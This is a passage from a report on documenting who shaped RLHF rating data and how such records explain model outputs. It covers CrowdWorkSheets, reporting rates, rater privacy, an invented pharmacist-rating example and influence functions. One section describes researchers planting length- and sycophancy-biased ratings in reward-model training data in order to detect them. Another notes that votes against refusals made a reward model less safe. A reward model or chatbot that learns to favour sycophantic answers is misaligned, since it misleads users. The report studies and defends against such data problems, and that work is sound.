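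*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows its idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. A dataset's datasheet describes its purpose, contents, collection method and recommended uses. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists some of the questions a datasheet answers, including who created the dataset, on whose behalf and with whose funding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a datasheet for every training dataset that enters a registry, and including the decisions behind the data so that the next user doesn't have to reconstruct them.

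Both formats cover a whole dataset, and rating is only one part of that. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) has 25 questions about rating work alone. It objects to the common assumption that crowdworkers are interchangeable. The table condenses its questions, which follow the order in which the work is done.

| Stage | Questions for the developer |
|---|---|
| Formulating the task | Which parts are subjective? What do you assume about raters? How did you choose and test the wording? What risks did raters face, and did they know beforehand? What exactly did the instructions say? |
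| Selecting raters | Which perspectives should have priority, and how did you find them? Which would be harmful, and how did you screen them out? Did you select by demographic traits? What is the overall make-up of the pool? Could those traits have affected the ratings? Does the pool include the communities that a trained model may affect? |
| Choosing a platform | Which platform did you use? Why? Did it supply the raters you wanted? How could they communicate with you, and did this affect the ratings? How much did they earn, and by what standard? |
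| Analysing the ratings | How did you define and check quality? What patterns of disagreement did you find? Did you look for their sources? How do individual ratings relate to the final labels? |
| Release and maintenance | Might the ratings go out of date, and will you update them? Which changed definitions would make them less useful? Will you track or limit their use? Did raters know how you would release the data, and will they hear about changes? Can they withdraw their ratings? |

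Some of these questions address problems that earlier studies found. Workers tend to assume that the client knows best, so they guess what it wants instead of pointing out an ambiguity. A record of how raters could ask questions, and whether they did, helps a reader judge how much they guessed. Credentials can also be misleading. Díaz and colleagues cite a study in which medical experts were more likely than other people to say that a text stated a medical relation when it did not, because they already knew the relation was true.

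Díaz and colleagues also fill in the form for a hypothetical project in which people who have experienced online harassment rate 20,000 tweets for toxicity. The raters earn $6.25 for 40 tweets, which should take at most 15 minutes, so they earn at least $25 an hour. Each batch includes an attention check, two repeated tweets and two tweets that the researchers have already labelled. The researchers discard a batch if the rater fails two or more of these five checks, which removes 12% of the data. They also exclude candidates who do not rate certain tweets as toxic. The form therefore shows readers that the researchers' own view of toxicity limited whose judgements they collected.

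Two of the answers in this example conflict. Before raters start, the researchers tell them about steps to prevent anyone from linking their responses to their demographic information, yet the researchers release each response with the rater's demographics, grouped into broad bands. Díaz and colleagues don't present the answers as a model to copy. Filling in such a form before recruiting anyone could help a developer catch a conflict like this while it can still correct what it tells raters.

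For RLHF, the form's main weakness is that it addresses the developer as a single "you". A reader finds out how the developer defined quality, but not whether a researcher, a policy team or a vendor chose the definition. The form also has no questions about steps a model performed.

### What researchers report and omit

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this information researchers publish. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading language-processing venues between 2018 and 2025 for 34 terms such as "human evaluation", and found 1,995 candidate papers. They then used Gemini-3.1-Pro to extract 26 categories of information about each rating task from the full text. A rating task is a set of judgements that people made on the same data under the same instructions. This process identified 2,667 tasks in 1,603 papers.

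Papers reported the recruitment method for 90.4% of tasks, raters' expertise for 86.5% and the number of items for 86.0%. They released usable guidelines for only 34.1%, and reported raters' language proficiency for 24.0% and training for 18.7%. Readers therefore usually know roughly who the raters were, but seldom what instructions or training they received.

Even the high figures overstate how much papers disclose about their raters. A paper gets credit for reporting recruitment if it places raters in a broad category, such as crowdworkers or the paper's own authors. It gets credit for reporting expertise if the task needs no special knowledge, which was true of about 40% of tasks. By the counts in the appendix of the paper that reports these figures, only about 47% of tasks came with some indication of the raters' expertise.

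To compare tasks, Kunilovskaya and colleagues calculated a "reportage score" for each task t:

score(t) = |R(t)| / |A(t)|

A(t) is the set of details that apply to the task, R(t) is the set of those the paper reports, and the bars mean the size of each set. Ten details apply to every task: guidelines, recruitment, training, expertise, language proficiency, education, number of raters, number of items, pay, and any filtering of ratings after collection. Tasks about subjective language add the raters' age, gender, country of origin, country of residence and politics. Six more details apply only in some cases. For example, a task with one rater has no agreement to report, and a task without crowdworkers has no crowdworker screening.

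A paper that reports 9 of 12 applicable details scores 0.75. If the task concerned hate speech, five demographic details would also apply, and omitting all of them would lower the score to 9/17, or 0.53.

The researchers used these scores to examine the effect of the Responsible NLP Checklist, which the main conferences introduced in 2022 with questions for authors about their data, annotation and ethics. The checklist looks successful in a simple comparison of the years before and after its introduction.

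| Detail | Share of tasks, 2018–2021 | Share of tasks, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Released guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Rater training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Whether raters received pay | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| Number of raters | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Raters per item | 68.9% | 63.2% |
| Filtering after collection | 28.1% | 23.9% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |

But scores had been rising steadily before 2022. When the researchers extended the earlier trend and compared it with later scores, they found a modest upward shift in 2022 and then slower growth than before. They concluded that there was no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement from the checklist. The checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading, since another major conference, NeurIPS, had introduced a similar one in 2021.

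A change in the mix of papers may also have contributed to the levelling off. Tasks that evaluate a model's output became much more common, and papers report less about them than about tasks that build a dataset. This can't be the whole explanation, because scores for both kinds of task levelled off at about the same time. The projected trend is also uncertain, because there are only four years of data from before the checklist.

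To test Gemini's answers, 12 researchers coded 72 tasks by hand and settled their disagreements. Gemini matched the settled answers on 79.9% of entries (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.606), about as often as two people coding the same task had agreed with each other (79.2%, alpha of 0.585). On whether a paper had released usable guidelines, Gemini matched only 71.9% of the answers (alpha of 0.43), so the 34.1% figure is approximate. The keyword search may also have favoured papers that pay more attention to human rating. When the researchers drew a random sample for comparison, the statistically significant differences averaged 5.2 percentage points, and the largest was 18.

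The score also treats all details as equally important, so reporting the number of items counts as much as releasing the guidelines. Researchers who report giving raters no training get no more credit than those who don't mention training. Gemini had instructions to count education as reported whenever raters were experts, and 855 of the 1,064 tasks credited with reporting education had expert raters. An omission doesn't prove that the researchers skipped a step, as Kunilovskaya and colleagues acknowledge.

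### A record organised by contributor

The template below for RLHF records reuses the questions from CrowdWorkSheets but links each answer to whoever made the decision. Its last row follows Kunilovskaya and colleagues' advice for ratings that a model produces.

| Contributor | What to write down | Level of detail | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy setter | Purpose of the ratings, raters' role, policy version, who may overrule raters | Job title or team, for each project | Before recruitment |
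| Guideline writer | Full text, version number, reason for each change | Person or team, for each version | Before raters see the version |
| Author of gold labels | Each label, the evidence for it, any dissent, the author's qualifications | Person, for each label | Before rating starts |
| Raters | Each rating, time taken, any "unsure" answer; relevant qualifications, languages, training and pay | Pseudonym for ratings, group for background | Background at recruitment, ratings automatically |
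| Reviewers | Original rating, changed or removed rating, reason | Person, for each change | When making the change |
| Rubric writer | Criteria, weights, sources, any help from AI | Person, for each rubric | Before anyone scores with it |
| Person who chose the aggregation rule | Rule, weights, treatment of ties and exclusions | Person or team, for each batch | Before seeing the ratings |
| Approver | Permitted uses, known problems, any result rejected | Job title, for each batch | Before training |
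| Models | Step performed, exact version, prompt, context supplied, settings, how people checked the output | Each run | Automatically, during the run |

Timing matters most for the aggregation rule, because a developer that chooses the rule after seeing the ratings can choose the result. If the developer has a good reason to change the rule later, it should add the new rule and the reason without deleting the old entry. Version numbers serve a similar purpose. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, gives its annotations version numbers because several replace figures in earlier papers, and readers need to know which version a figure came from.

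One person may appear in several rows. If the guideline writer also sets the gold labels and reviews disputed ratings, a mistaken belief they hold could pass through all three steps without anyone else checking it.

### An invented example: medication doses

The following invented record describes a batch of ratings that a developer collects to train a reward model on answers about medicines.

| Entry | Invented content |
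|---|---|
| Purpose | Batch MD-07, 600 chatbot answers to questions about doses of common medicines |
| Raters' role and question | Evidence about facts. "Using the reference provided, is this dose correct for the person described?" Yes, no or unsure |
| Policy | Head of health policy, 2 March 2026. Product staff may not overrule a pharmacist on a dose |
| Guidelines | Two staff pharmacists. Version 1.1 (9 March) for answers 1–200, version 1.2 (16 March) for answers 201–600. Version 1.2 adds that an answer is wrong if it omits the maximum daily dose |
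| Gold labels | The same two staff pharmacists, 6 March. 15 correct and 15 wrong answers, judged against the March 2026 edition of a prescribing reference. Three labels changed from correct to wrong on 16 March |
| Raters | 12 licensed pharmacists, P01 to P12, hired through a vendor. Fluent in English, one hour of training, $90 an hour, four minutes per answer. Three raters per answer, 1,800 ratings in total |
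| Aggregation rule | Training-data lead, 5 March. Unanimous yes or no verdicts stand, and a reviewer decides the rest |
| Review | A hospital pharmacist, 23–25 March. Decided 90 disputed answers, going against a majority of raters on 12 and removing 6 as ambiguous |
| Rubrics | None |
| Models | Model A wrote 640 answers. Model B removed 40 that contained no dose, and a staff member read all 40. Versions, prompts and settings in the run log |
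| Approval | Head of medical safety, 30 March. 594 answers approved for training on dose accuracy only. Known problem: nobody has re-rated answers 1–200 under version 1.2 |

A few months later, people in the company might have questions that the training data alone could not settle.

| Later question | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Why did raters approve an answer that omits the maximum daily dose? | If it is among the first 200, they judged it before the rule existed. If not, they missed the omission or the reviewer allowed it, and the individual entries show which |
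| How much would it cost to re-rate the early answers? | 200 answers with three ratings of four minutes each take 40 hours, or $3,600 |
| The prescribing reference has changed a dose. What needs checking? | The gold labels and ratings for that medicine, which relied on the March edition |
| Did the reviewer change the outcome? | Yes, for the 12 answers on which the reviewer went against the majority and the 6 removed |
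| Can another team use the batch to train a friendlier tone? | No. Raters judged only the dose, and the approval covers nothing else |
| Did anyone independent check the gold labels? | No. The people who wrote the guidelines also wrote the labels |

The record would not prove that the ratings are right. Three pharmacists agreed on 510 of the answers, so under the aggregation rule no reviewer read those. If all three had relied on the same outdated habit, the error would be in the training data. But a reader of the record would know that these verdicts went unreviewed, and could ask a fourth pharmacist to check a sample of them.

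### Asking raters where their judgements come from

A record of a rater's licence and reference book covers much of what they relied on to judge a dose, but the background relevant to judging fairness is harder to write down in advance. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked raters to describe that background themselves. They recruited 30 raters through Prolific and later interviewed five of them for an hour each.

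Participants first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how each had affected their life. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretary and one for a beauty product, which the researchers had filled with cues about discrimination. Finally, they highlighted the passages that informed their judgement, attached one or more parts of their identity to each, and explained the connection. They could choose these parts from a list that included age, class, religion and native language, or add their own.

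The answers contained information that a fixed demographic profile would not have included. One Black woman drew on her gender when she criticised the job advertisement and on her ethnicity when she criticised the skincare advertisement. A man who had never faced discrimination in hiring said he had imagined himself in that position. Several participants described what they could not judge well, such as the difficulties of disabled people. Another participant first rated the job advertisement "very fair", but on reflection noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude perfectly fluent bilingual people. A developer that had collected only her first rating would not have learned of this objection.

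The explanations were not always usable. One participant highlighted the word "exclusive" without saying whether she thought it was good or bad. Another wrote about people who couldn't afford luxury products but labelled the comment with her gender instead of her class. Some wrote only a word or two, which Arzberger and colleagues interpret as a decision not to invest more effort or emotion, though confusion or haste could also explain it.

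Reflection was painful for some participants. One man became emotional when he thought about fitting in as a child, and a white woman described guilt about her advantages. Another woman felt uncomfortable giving intimate information until she was reassured that Prolific would not share it. A developer that asks for this kind of reflection should warn people beforehand, let them skip questions without losing pay and count the extra time as work.

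The study can't show how much the method improves ratings, because it had no comparison group that rated the texts without reflecting. The design may also have created some of the connections it recorded between judgements and identity, because participants had to make those connections just after thinking about their ethnicity, gender and ability. An explanation can be sincere without describing what produced the rating, as in Ghafouri and colleagues' account of preferences that people form on the spot.

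The task took 32 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, so two texts cost about £4.80 per person. At that price, explaining 10,000 ratings would cost £24,000, though experienced raters would not need to repeat the introduction. Arzberger and colleagues suggest using the method selectively, for high-stakes or morally complex cases. A developer could start with items on which stable, careful raters disagree, since their explanations might show whether they read the question differently or want different things.

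### Protecting the raters

The more a record contains about raters, the easier it becomes to identify them. Deleting names gives only limited protection. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of software that anonymises text, points out that the risk depends on how rare a person's traits are, separately and in combination. A 30-year-old female chief executive is easier to identify than a 50-year-old male one. In the invented example, sorting the 12 pharmacists by gender, four age bands and three countries would create 24 possible groups, so many of the pharmacists would probably be the only person in their group.

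Good reporting and privacy can conflict. Kunilovskaya and colleagues present a 2023 paper by Haber and colleagues as an example of comprehensive reporting. That paper describes 14 raters, including one who identified as Javanese, one as Minang and one as being from Flores. Anyone who knew someone from Flores who had done this kind of work could reasonably guess that the paper was describing them. The paper does give separate totals for ethnicity, age and gender, which makes it harder to profile one person.

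Pseudonyms are the simplest protection for individual ratings. In *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset of face-similarity judgements, the researchers replaced each worker's Mechanical Turk identifier with a random one, and the workers consented to having their demographic details published. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that releasing individual ratings this way usually carries little risk when the raters are consenting professionals and the data don't tie them closely to an institution or a time. That argument is reasonable for doctors who label scans but less reassuring for people who rate hundreds of answers about religion or politics, because the ratings themselves may reveal what they believe.

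A developer can keep the list that links pseudonyms to people separate from the ratings, for instance with the vendor, and give its engineers only the pseudonyms. Destroying the list would be safer, but raters could then not withdraw their ratings, as in the hypothetical toxicity project, where the researchers had no way to find a given person's ratings. With a separate list, a rater can still ask for deletion. Deletion keeps the ratings out of future training but does not undo their effect on a model already trained on them.

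Publishing rater details by group removes much of the remaining risk. *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work on CrowdWorkSheets, recommended publishing overall statistics about the pool and, where applicable, the individual responses to each item. The developer can set a minimum group size, such as ten, and merge smaller groups. It also has to check that readers can't work out a hidden group by subtraction. If a pool of 12 is reported to include 11 women, for example, readers can infer that the other rater is a man. For the invented batch, the public version could describe the raters as 12 licensed pharmacists fluent in English.

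Researchers sometimes need more detail than the public does. In the hypothetical toxicity project, applicants for the data have to give their affiliation, contact details and intended use, and the team reviews uses of demographic information especially closely. A developer could do the same for pseudonymous ratings, and restrict written reflections further because people's stories can identify them.

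Some information about raters is better left uncollected. Their politics and ethnicity, for example, have no obvious bearing on whether a dose is correct. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that reporting standards should not push researchers to gather sensitive data they don't need, and *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) makes a similar point about predicting individual raters' judgements. Less invasive questions may work as well as extensive demographic ones. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) found that survey answers about people's online preferences were very useful for predicting their ratings.

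Raters also need protection from the companies they work for. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had done work that was rejected or not paid for. A complete history of each person's speed, errors and disagreements would make it easier to justify rejecting work or withholding pay, and a developer could also use it to blame a rater for a model's mistake. The record should therefore list raters under pseudonyms but identify the people who set policy and approve results by job title, because they have the power to change the outcome. Managers who decide on pay or dismissal should not have access to raters' written reflections.

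The remaining objection is the effort that documentation takes. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that datasheets contain more than fifty questions. It provides them for three popular datasets but introduces a shorter format for the rest, because full datasheets would not scale to a larger collection with limited resources. A developer can also save effort by writing the policy and guideline entries once for many batches and having software log the ratings.

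Reconstructing the information later is also expensive, and sometimes impossible. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that their hand-coding cost about €6,300 in staff time, or roughly €150 for each of the 41 papers that yielded usable results. They excluded another 20 papers because they could not determine how many rating tasks a paper contained or found its tasks too complex to code. A developer with little time should therefore first record the individual ratings, the guideline versions and the names of the decision-makers, which are the hardest to recover once the project has ended.

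## Explaining a model's output from the record

When InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin, its developers could suggest a cause because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility. Someone who had only the finished model could not have suggested it. But the developers only suspected this cause, and the instruction may have had little to do with that answer.

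The case for recording human contributions as a way to explain a model's decisions rests on three premises:

1. People's choices partly cause what the model does.
2. An explanation that stops at the reward score leaves out those people's reasons.
3. Nobody can recover the reasons later unless someone wrote them down.

### Whether the premises hold

Experiments support the idea that raters' judgements partly cause a model's behaviour. When Ali and colleagues trained models on women's ratings instead of men's and kept everything else the same, the models were less toxic. However, their choice of training method had about four times as large an effect.

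A reward score leaves out people's reasons. If a hedging answer scores 0.5 higher than a direct one, the gap could come from an instruction, from raters' own taste for caution, or from the greater length of hedging answers. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a way to look inside the reward model using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. GPT-4o then describes each feature, and the researchers check whether the feature rises or falls with human preference. One feature responded to calculations and programming, another to privacy and respect. These features may be all a developer needs to fix a fault, but they don't show whether raters liked respectful answers or followed a rule that required them.

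Software can find broad patterns in ratings even when raters give no explanations. But facts about the process, such as which guidelines raters followed, are lost unless someone records them, because different guidelines can produce identical ratings. Recording raters' own reasons helps less than one might expect, because people don't always know what influenced them.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses 29,347 answers from PRISM to compare the qualities people said mattered to them with the qualities they rewarded. PRISM's 1,396 participants said beforehand how much seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, mattered to them. After each conversation, they also scored how important each quality had been in choosing their favourite answer.

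Participants who prioritised a quality tended to favour models that other people considered strong on it, but they did not favour answers that scored higher on the researchers' text measures of that quality. The reasons they gave for a choice also followed their impression of the answer more closely than its measurable features. On average, they rated helpfulness 83 out of 100 as a reason and factuality 79. Scores that are consistently this high do little to distinguish one choice from another.

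Specific requests were more informative. People who asked in writing for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. Asking raters what an answer should have done differently would therefore probably improve a record more than asking them to score a list of qualities. Memory may explain some of the mismatch, because participants gave their reasons at the end of a conversation for a choice they had made in its first turn.

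### Who set the rule and how people applied it

A process explanation covers who decided what the model should do, what they told the raters, and how people checked and combined the ratings. A rating record supports this kind of explanation best.

*Explaining decisions made with AI* is official UK guidance on such explanations, written by the ICO, the country's data protection regulator, with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. It is for organisations that use AI to make or support decisions about individuals, such as whether to grant a loan. Few chatbot answers are decisions of that kind, but the distinctions in the guidance are still useful.

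The ICO chapter *What goes into an explanation?* separates process-based explanations, which show that an organisation followed good practice in building and using a system, from outcome-based ones, which give the reasoning behind a particular result. It lists six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Two of these, responsibility and data, closely match a rating record. A responsibility explanation identifies who was accountable at each stage, including any outside suppliers, and is, strictly speaking, entirely process-based according to the ICO. A data explanation covers who chose and collected the training data, how they vetted data from third parties, and how they dealt with quality problems.

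The ICO's guidance on explaining AI decisions is still available but may change. It dates from May 2020, according to Hackston's *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI'* (2021). The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes it as good practice, not a statutory code. The ICO put the guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. In *our plan of action*, the ICO also promised a statutory code on AI and automated decisions that would cover explainability. In June 2026 it listed the code as work for the coming year. It was still gathering evidence for the code that autumn, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026).

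In the invented medication example, suppose the trained chatbot gives a correct dose but leaves out the daily maximum. A process explanation would include the fact that raters judged some of the answers before the rule about maximum doses existed, and the names of those who wrote the guidelines and approved the batch. A user would learn whom to hold responsible, and the developer would learn what to re-rate. But the explanation would be just as accurate if the chatbot had learned the omission from websites in its pretraining data. *Process transparency*, a PyKale course text, states that a complete understanding of a decision requires information about both the process and the system's logic.

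### What the ratings as a whole reward

A pattern explanation describes what raters favour across a whole set of ratings. For the pumpkin answer, it would address whether contractors generally preferred hedged answers.

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) searched datasets for human values. They drew up seven categories from journals of philosophy, ethics and related fields, and five researchers used them to label 6,501 items from Anthropic's 2022 data. The researchers agreed well on a shared set of 200 items (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85). Information seeking accounted for 37% of the items and wisdom or knowledge for 31%, but justice and rights for only 3%. The team then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to about 410,000 items from three datasets. People checked 500 of its labels and found 84% correct.

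These percentages describe what the conversations contain, not what raters preferred. Obi and colleagues labelled both chosen and rejected answers, so a question about a recipe can count as information seeking whichever answer the rater chose. A developer can use their method to check whether its data contain little about justice, but not to predict ratings.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding principles that predict ratings. It reverses Constitutional AI, which uses principles to produce ratings. The researchers give a language model pairs of answers, marked with the rater's choice, and the model proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then uses each remaining principle to predict the choice in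 every pair, and the researchers keep the principles with the largest surplus of correct over incorrect predictions.

The researchers tested the principles by giving them to a model and asking it to predict ratings it had not seen. On ordinary ratings from the AlpacaEval dataset, the principles did not help GPT-4o, which already shared most of the raters' preferences. The researchers then reversed every rating, so that the worse answer counted as the winner. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed ratings without principles and 66% with principles drawn from 65 examples. In a larger version with 324 examples, it matched 34% without principles and 61% with them. The method can therefore find preferences that a model doesn't share. On ordinary ratings, however, a developer can't easily tell whether the predictions come from the principles or from the model's own preferences.

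The researchers also tested some suspicious principles on larger datasets. The table shows how often each principle predicted the rater's choice when it applied. The figures in brackets show the share of pairs to which it applied.

| Principle: choose the answer that... | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy | 57% (97%) | 58% (97%) |
| uses a numbered list | 62% (46%) | 72% (18%) |
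| puts neutrality above information | 41% (10%) | 58% (46%) |

Among 100 PRISM pairs, the principle about length gets about 56 right and 41 wrong, a surplus of 15. The principle about lists is more accurate but applies so rarely that its surplus is only about 8. The preference for length also varies between datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which gives a trait a positive score when people's choices encourage it, scored wordiness at 0.34 in MultiPref, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in Arena data.

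In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a newer method that doesn't need a language model to guess principles from individual choices. They converted the answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder found up to 32 features per dataset, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature, and a regression estimated how much that feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

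Across seven datasets, these readable features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An ordinary reward model, whose scores come without explanations, reached 0.766. The features achieved roughly two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. The test left out questions with objectively correct answers, so the results provide little evidence about ratings of answers on, for example, medicine doses.

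The features showed some direct conflicts between the datasets. In Arena data, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while in Anthropic's data, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. A developer that mixes the two sources trains on contradictory signals. In Anthropic's data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question also lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points, so raters do not always reward hedging. The same analysis of InstructGPT's ratings would show whether its contractors rewarded it.

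In one case, Movva and colleagues went beyond correlation by relabelling the Arena examples in which raters had voted against refusals of harmful requests. Safety on a standard test for reward models then improved by 37%, with no loss of overall performance. This is good evidence that those votes had made the reward model less safe.

None of these methods establishes why a rater made a choice. Findeis and colleagues warn that several lists of principles may fit the same ratings equally well, and that they cannot claim their own list reconstructs anyone's reasoning. In the Community Alignment data, 60% of raters' written explanations matched at least one of the four active features, and 40% matched none. Four features chosen at random produced a match 33% of the time.

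*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used GPT-4o to supply reasons for 18,319 Arena votes and grouped those reasons into 21 categories, led by clarity and thoroughness. When 50 other people saw the same answers, more than 70% of their responses included GPT-4o's reason for the vote. But like GPT-4o, these people were guessing at the voters' motives, so their agreement shows that the reasons were plausible, not that the voters had them.

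Raters' motives may not matter when explaining a model's output. If the clearest answers in a dataset happen to be the longest, a reward model may learn to reward length even though raters cared only about clarity. An explanation based on patterns in the ratings can therefore be correct about the model even if it misstates why raters preferred those answers.

### Which ratings moved one output

Explaining a single output means asking how it would have differed without certain ratings. Suppose the record contains 100 ratings that compare bulleted answers with answers in plain paragraphs. It shows that 62 favour the bullets and who gave each rating.

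| Source | Ratings | In favour of bullets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Everyone else | 70 | 35 | 50% |
| Total | 100 | 62 | 62% |

With the vendor's ratings included, the reward gap in favour of bullets is ln(62/38), or 0.49. If β, the setting that keeps the model near its starting point, is 0.1, a model that used bullets half the time before training would use them 99% of the time afterwards. Without those ratings, there is no preference for or against bullets, so the model would still use them half the time.

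A split this uneven is unlikely to be due to chance. If the vendor's ratings were a random 30 of the 100, the probability of at least 27 favouring bullets would be less than one in a thousand. But the split doesn't show that the vendor's raters were wrong. They may have followed a later version of the guidelines, judged different prompts, or been the only ones who read the answers on a phone. Readers can check the first two explanations against the record. Without the vendor's name on each rating, nobody would know there was a split to explain.

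Here the ratings are easy to recount. In a reward model with billions of parameters, retraining without each rating in turn would be far too expensive, so researchers estimate the result with an influence function:

influence of rating i on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

The symbol θ stands for all the reward model's adjustable numbers after training, and f is the quantity to be explained, such as the gap between two answers' scores. The loss ℓᵢ measures how badly the model predicts rating i, and ∇ lists how fast a quantity changes as each adjustable number changes. H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the average loss across all ratings, meaning how sharply that loss rises as the numbers move away from their trained values. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the direction in which the rating pushes the model, calculates how far the model would move, and converts that movement into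 a change in f. Removing one of n ratings changes f by about minus that rating's influence divided by n.

In the bullets example, the only adjustable number is the reward gap. Each rating for bullets has an influence of 1/0.62, or 1.6, and each rating against them has an influence of −1/0.38, or −2.6. Removing one favourable rating lowers the gap by about 0.016, and the model still uses bullets 99% of the time, so no single rater caused the style. Adding up the influences of the vendor's 30 ratings predicts a drop of 0.36, which would leave a gap of 0.13, but the true result is zero. The formula is exact only for tiny changes, and these ratings are nearly a third of the data. For a group that large, retraining without it is safer than adding up influences.

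### A test of influence functions on human ratings

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the formula to a reward model built on Llama-3-8B. They used 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness ratings and planted errors in them, altering 6.6% to favour longer answers in one version and 4.2% to favour sycophantic answers in another. They set f to the reward model's loss on a separate validation set, in which the better answers were concise or free of sycophancy. A rating with high influence made the reward model worse at recognising such answers.

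The method found the altered ratings with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for other statistical detectors. It also found real errors. When people examined the 100 original ratings with the most harmful influence on the concise set, they judged 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 ties, compared with 13 mislabelled in a random 100. A high score is therefore a good reason to review a rating, but not to delete it automatically.

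In a second experiment, the researchers simulated an expert, Alice, who rated 432 pairs of answers, and a non-expert, Bob, who rated 8,218. Both judged answers by correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but gave these qualities different weights. The researchers used influence scores to identify which of Bob's ratings helped or hurt the reward model's predictions of Alice's choices, and a program adjusted his weights accordingly. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8% and the reward model's accuracy by 2.2%. The experiment involved no human raters, and a person could hardly study thousands of scores.

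Storage and computing time are no longer the main obstacles. Storing the full gradients for 100,000 ratings would take up to 16 terabytes, but Min and colleagues compressed each rating's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compression took 11 hours, and calculating the influences then took about 90 seconds.

The accuracy of the estimates is a bigger problem. The formula assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which large neural networks don't have, and the researchers had to approximate the Hessian. Nobody can check the estimates against an exact calculation at this scale. The estimates also depend heavily on the validation set. As few as 50 examples were enough when they resembled the training data, but examples from another dataset lowered the AUC to 0.62.

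Most importantly for explaining outputs, the researchers measured how ratings affected a reward model's loss, not how they affected what a chatbot wrote. The formula allows other choices of f, so an investigator could use the difference between the reward model's scores for a chatbot's actual answer and an alternative. This would show which ratings pushed the reward model towards favouring the actual answer, but not the effect of reinforcement learning on the chatbot. With DPO, the ratings train the chatbot directly, so f could be the probability the chatbot assigns to the answer, but the experiment did not test this.

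### What else lies behind an answer

The same ratings can explain almost all of a model's behaviour or almost none of it, depending on the habits the model already had from pretraining and example answers. In the bullets example, a model that began with bullets 10% of the time would end at 94% after training on all 100 ratings, but would stay at 10% without the vendor's ratings. A model that began at 90% would end at 99.9% with the vendor's ratings and stay at 90% without them, so those ratings do little to explain why a particular answer has bullets. Because the ratings don't show how the model behaved before training on them, a developer has to keep the starting model and measure its behaviour.

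Usually no rater has seen the user's prompt, and the drop to 0.62 suggests that influence estimates become less reliable as the prompt differs more from the rated data.

A reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons may learn a preference from thousands of them, each with a small influence. A list of the ten most influential comparisons would then give the false impression that a few raters were decisive. Adding up influences by vendor, guideline version or topic makes more sense, but is possible only if the record includes these details for every rating.

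AI feedback adds steps between people's judgements and a chatbot's outputs. When a judge model trained on human ratings scores the chatbot's answers, an investigator could estimate a rating's influence on the judge, but would then have to trace the judge's effect on the chatbot. There are even more steps to trace when one model learns from another, as with NVIDIA's teacher and student models. If the judge works from written principles, the record can show who wrote them and exactly which version of the judge was used, but there may be no individual ratings to trace.

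### Which questions a record can answer

| Question | With a good record today | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who told raters to reward hedging, and when? | A direct answer | Whether the instruction affected this output |
| Do the ratings as a whole favour hedging? | A tendency that the developer can test on held-out ratings | Why raters chose as they did |
| Does a preference depend on one vendor? | A direct answer for the ratings, and for the reward model after retraining | Why the vendor's raters differed, unless the record shows a cause |
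| Which ratings pushed the reward model towards this answer? | A rough ranking for people to review | Exact shares, and the effect of later training |
| Why did the chatbot write this answer and not another? | Possible contributing causes | How much each one mattered |

In the bullets case, a developer could tell a user that 62 of 100 comparisons favoured bullets, that one vendor supplied 27 of those 62, and that the remaining raters split evenly. It could also say which guidelines the vendor's raters had followed. To claim that the user would have received plain paragraphs without the vendor's ratings, the developer would have to retrain the chatbot without them, ask it the same question many times, and count how often it used bullets.

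## What developers publish and what the law requires

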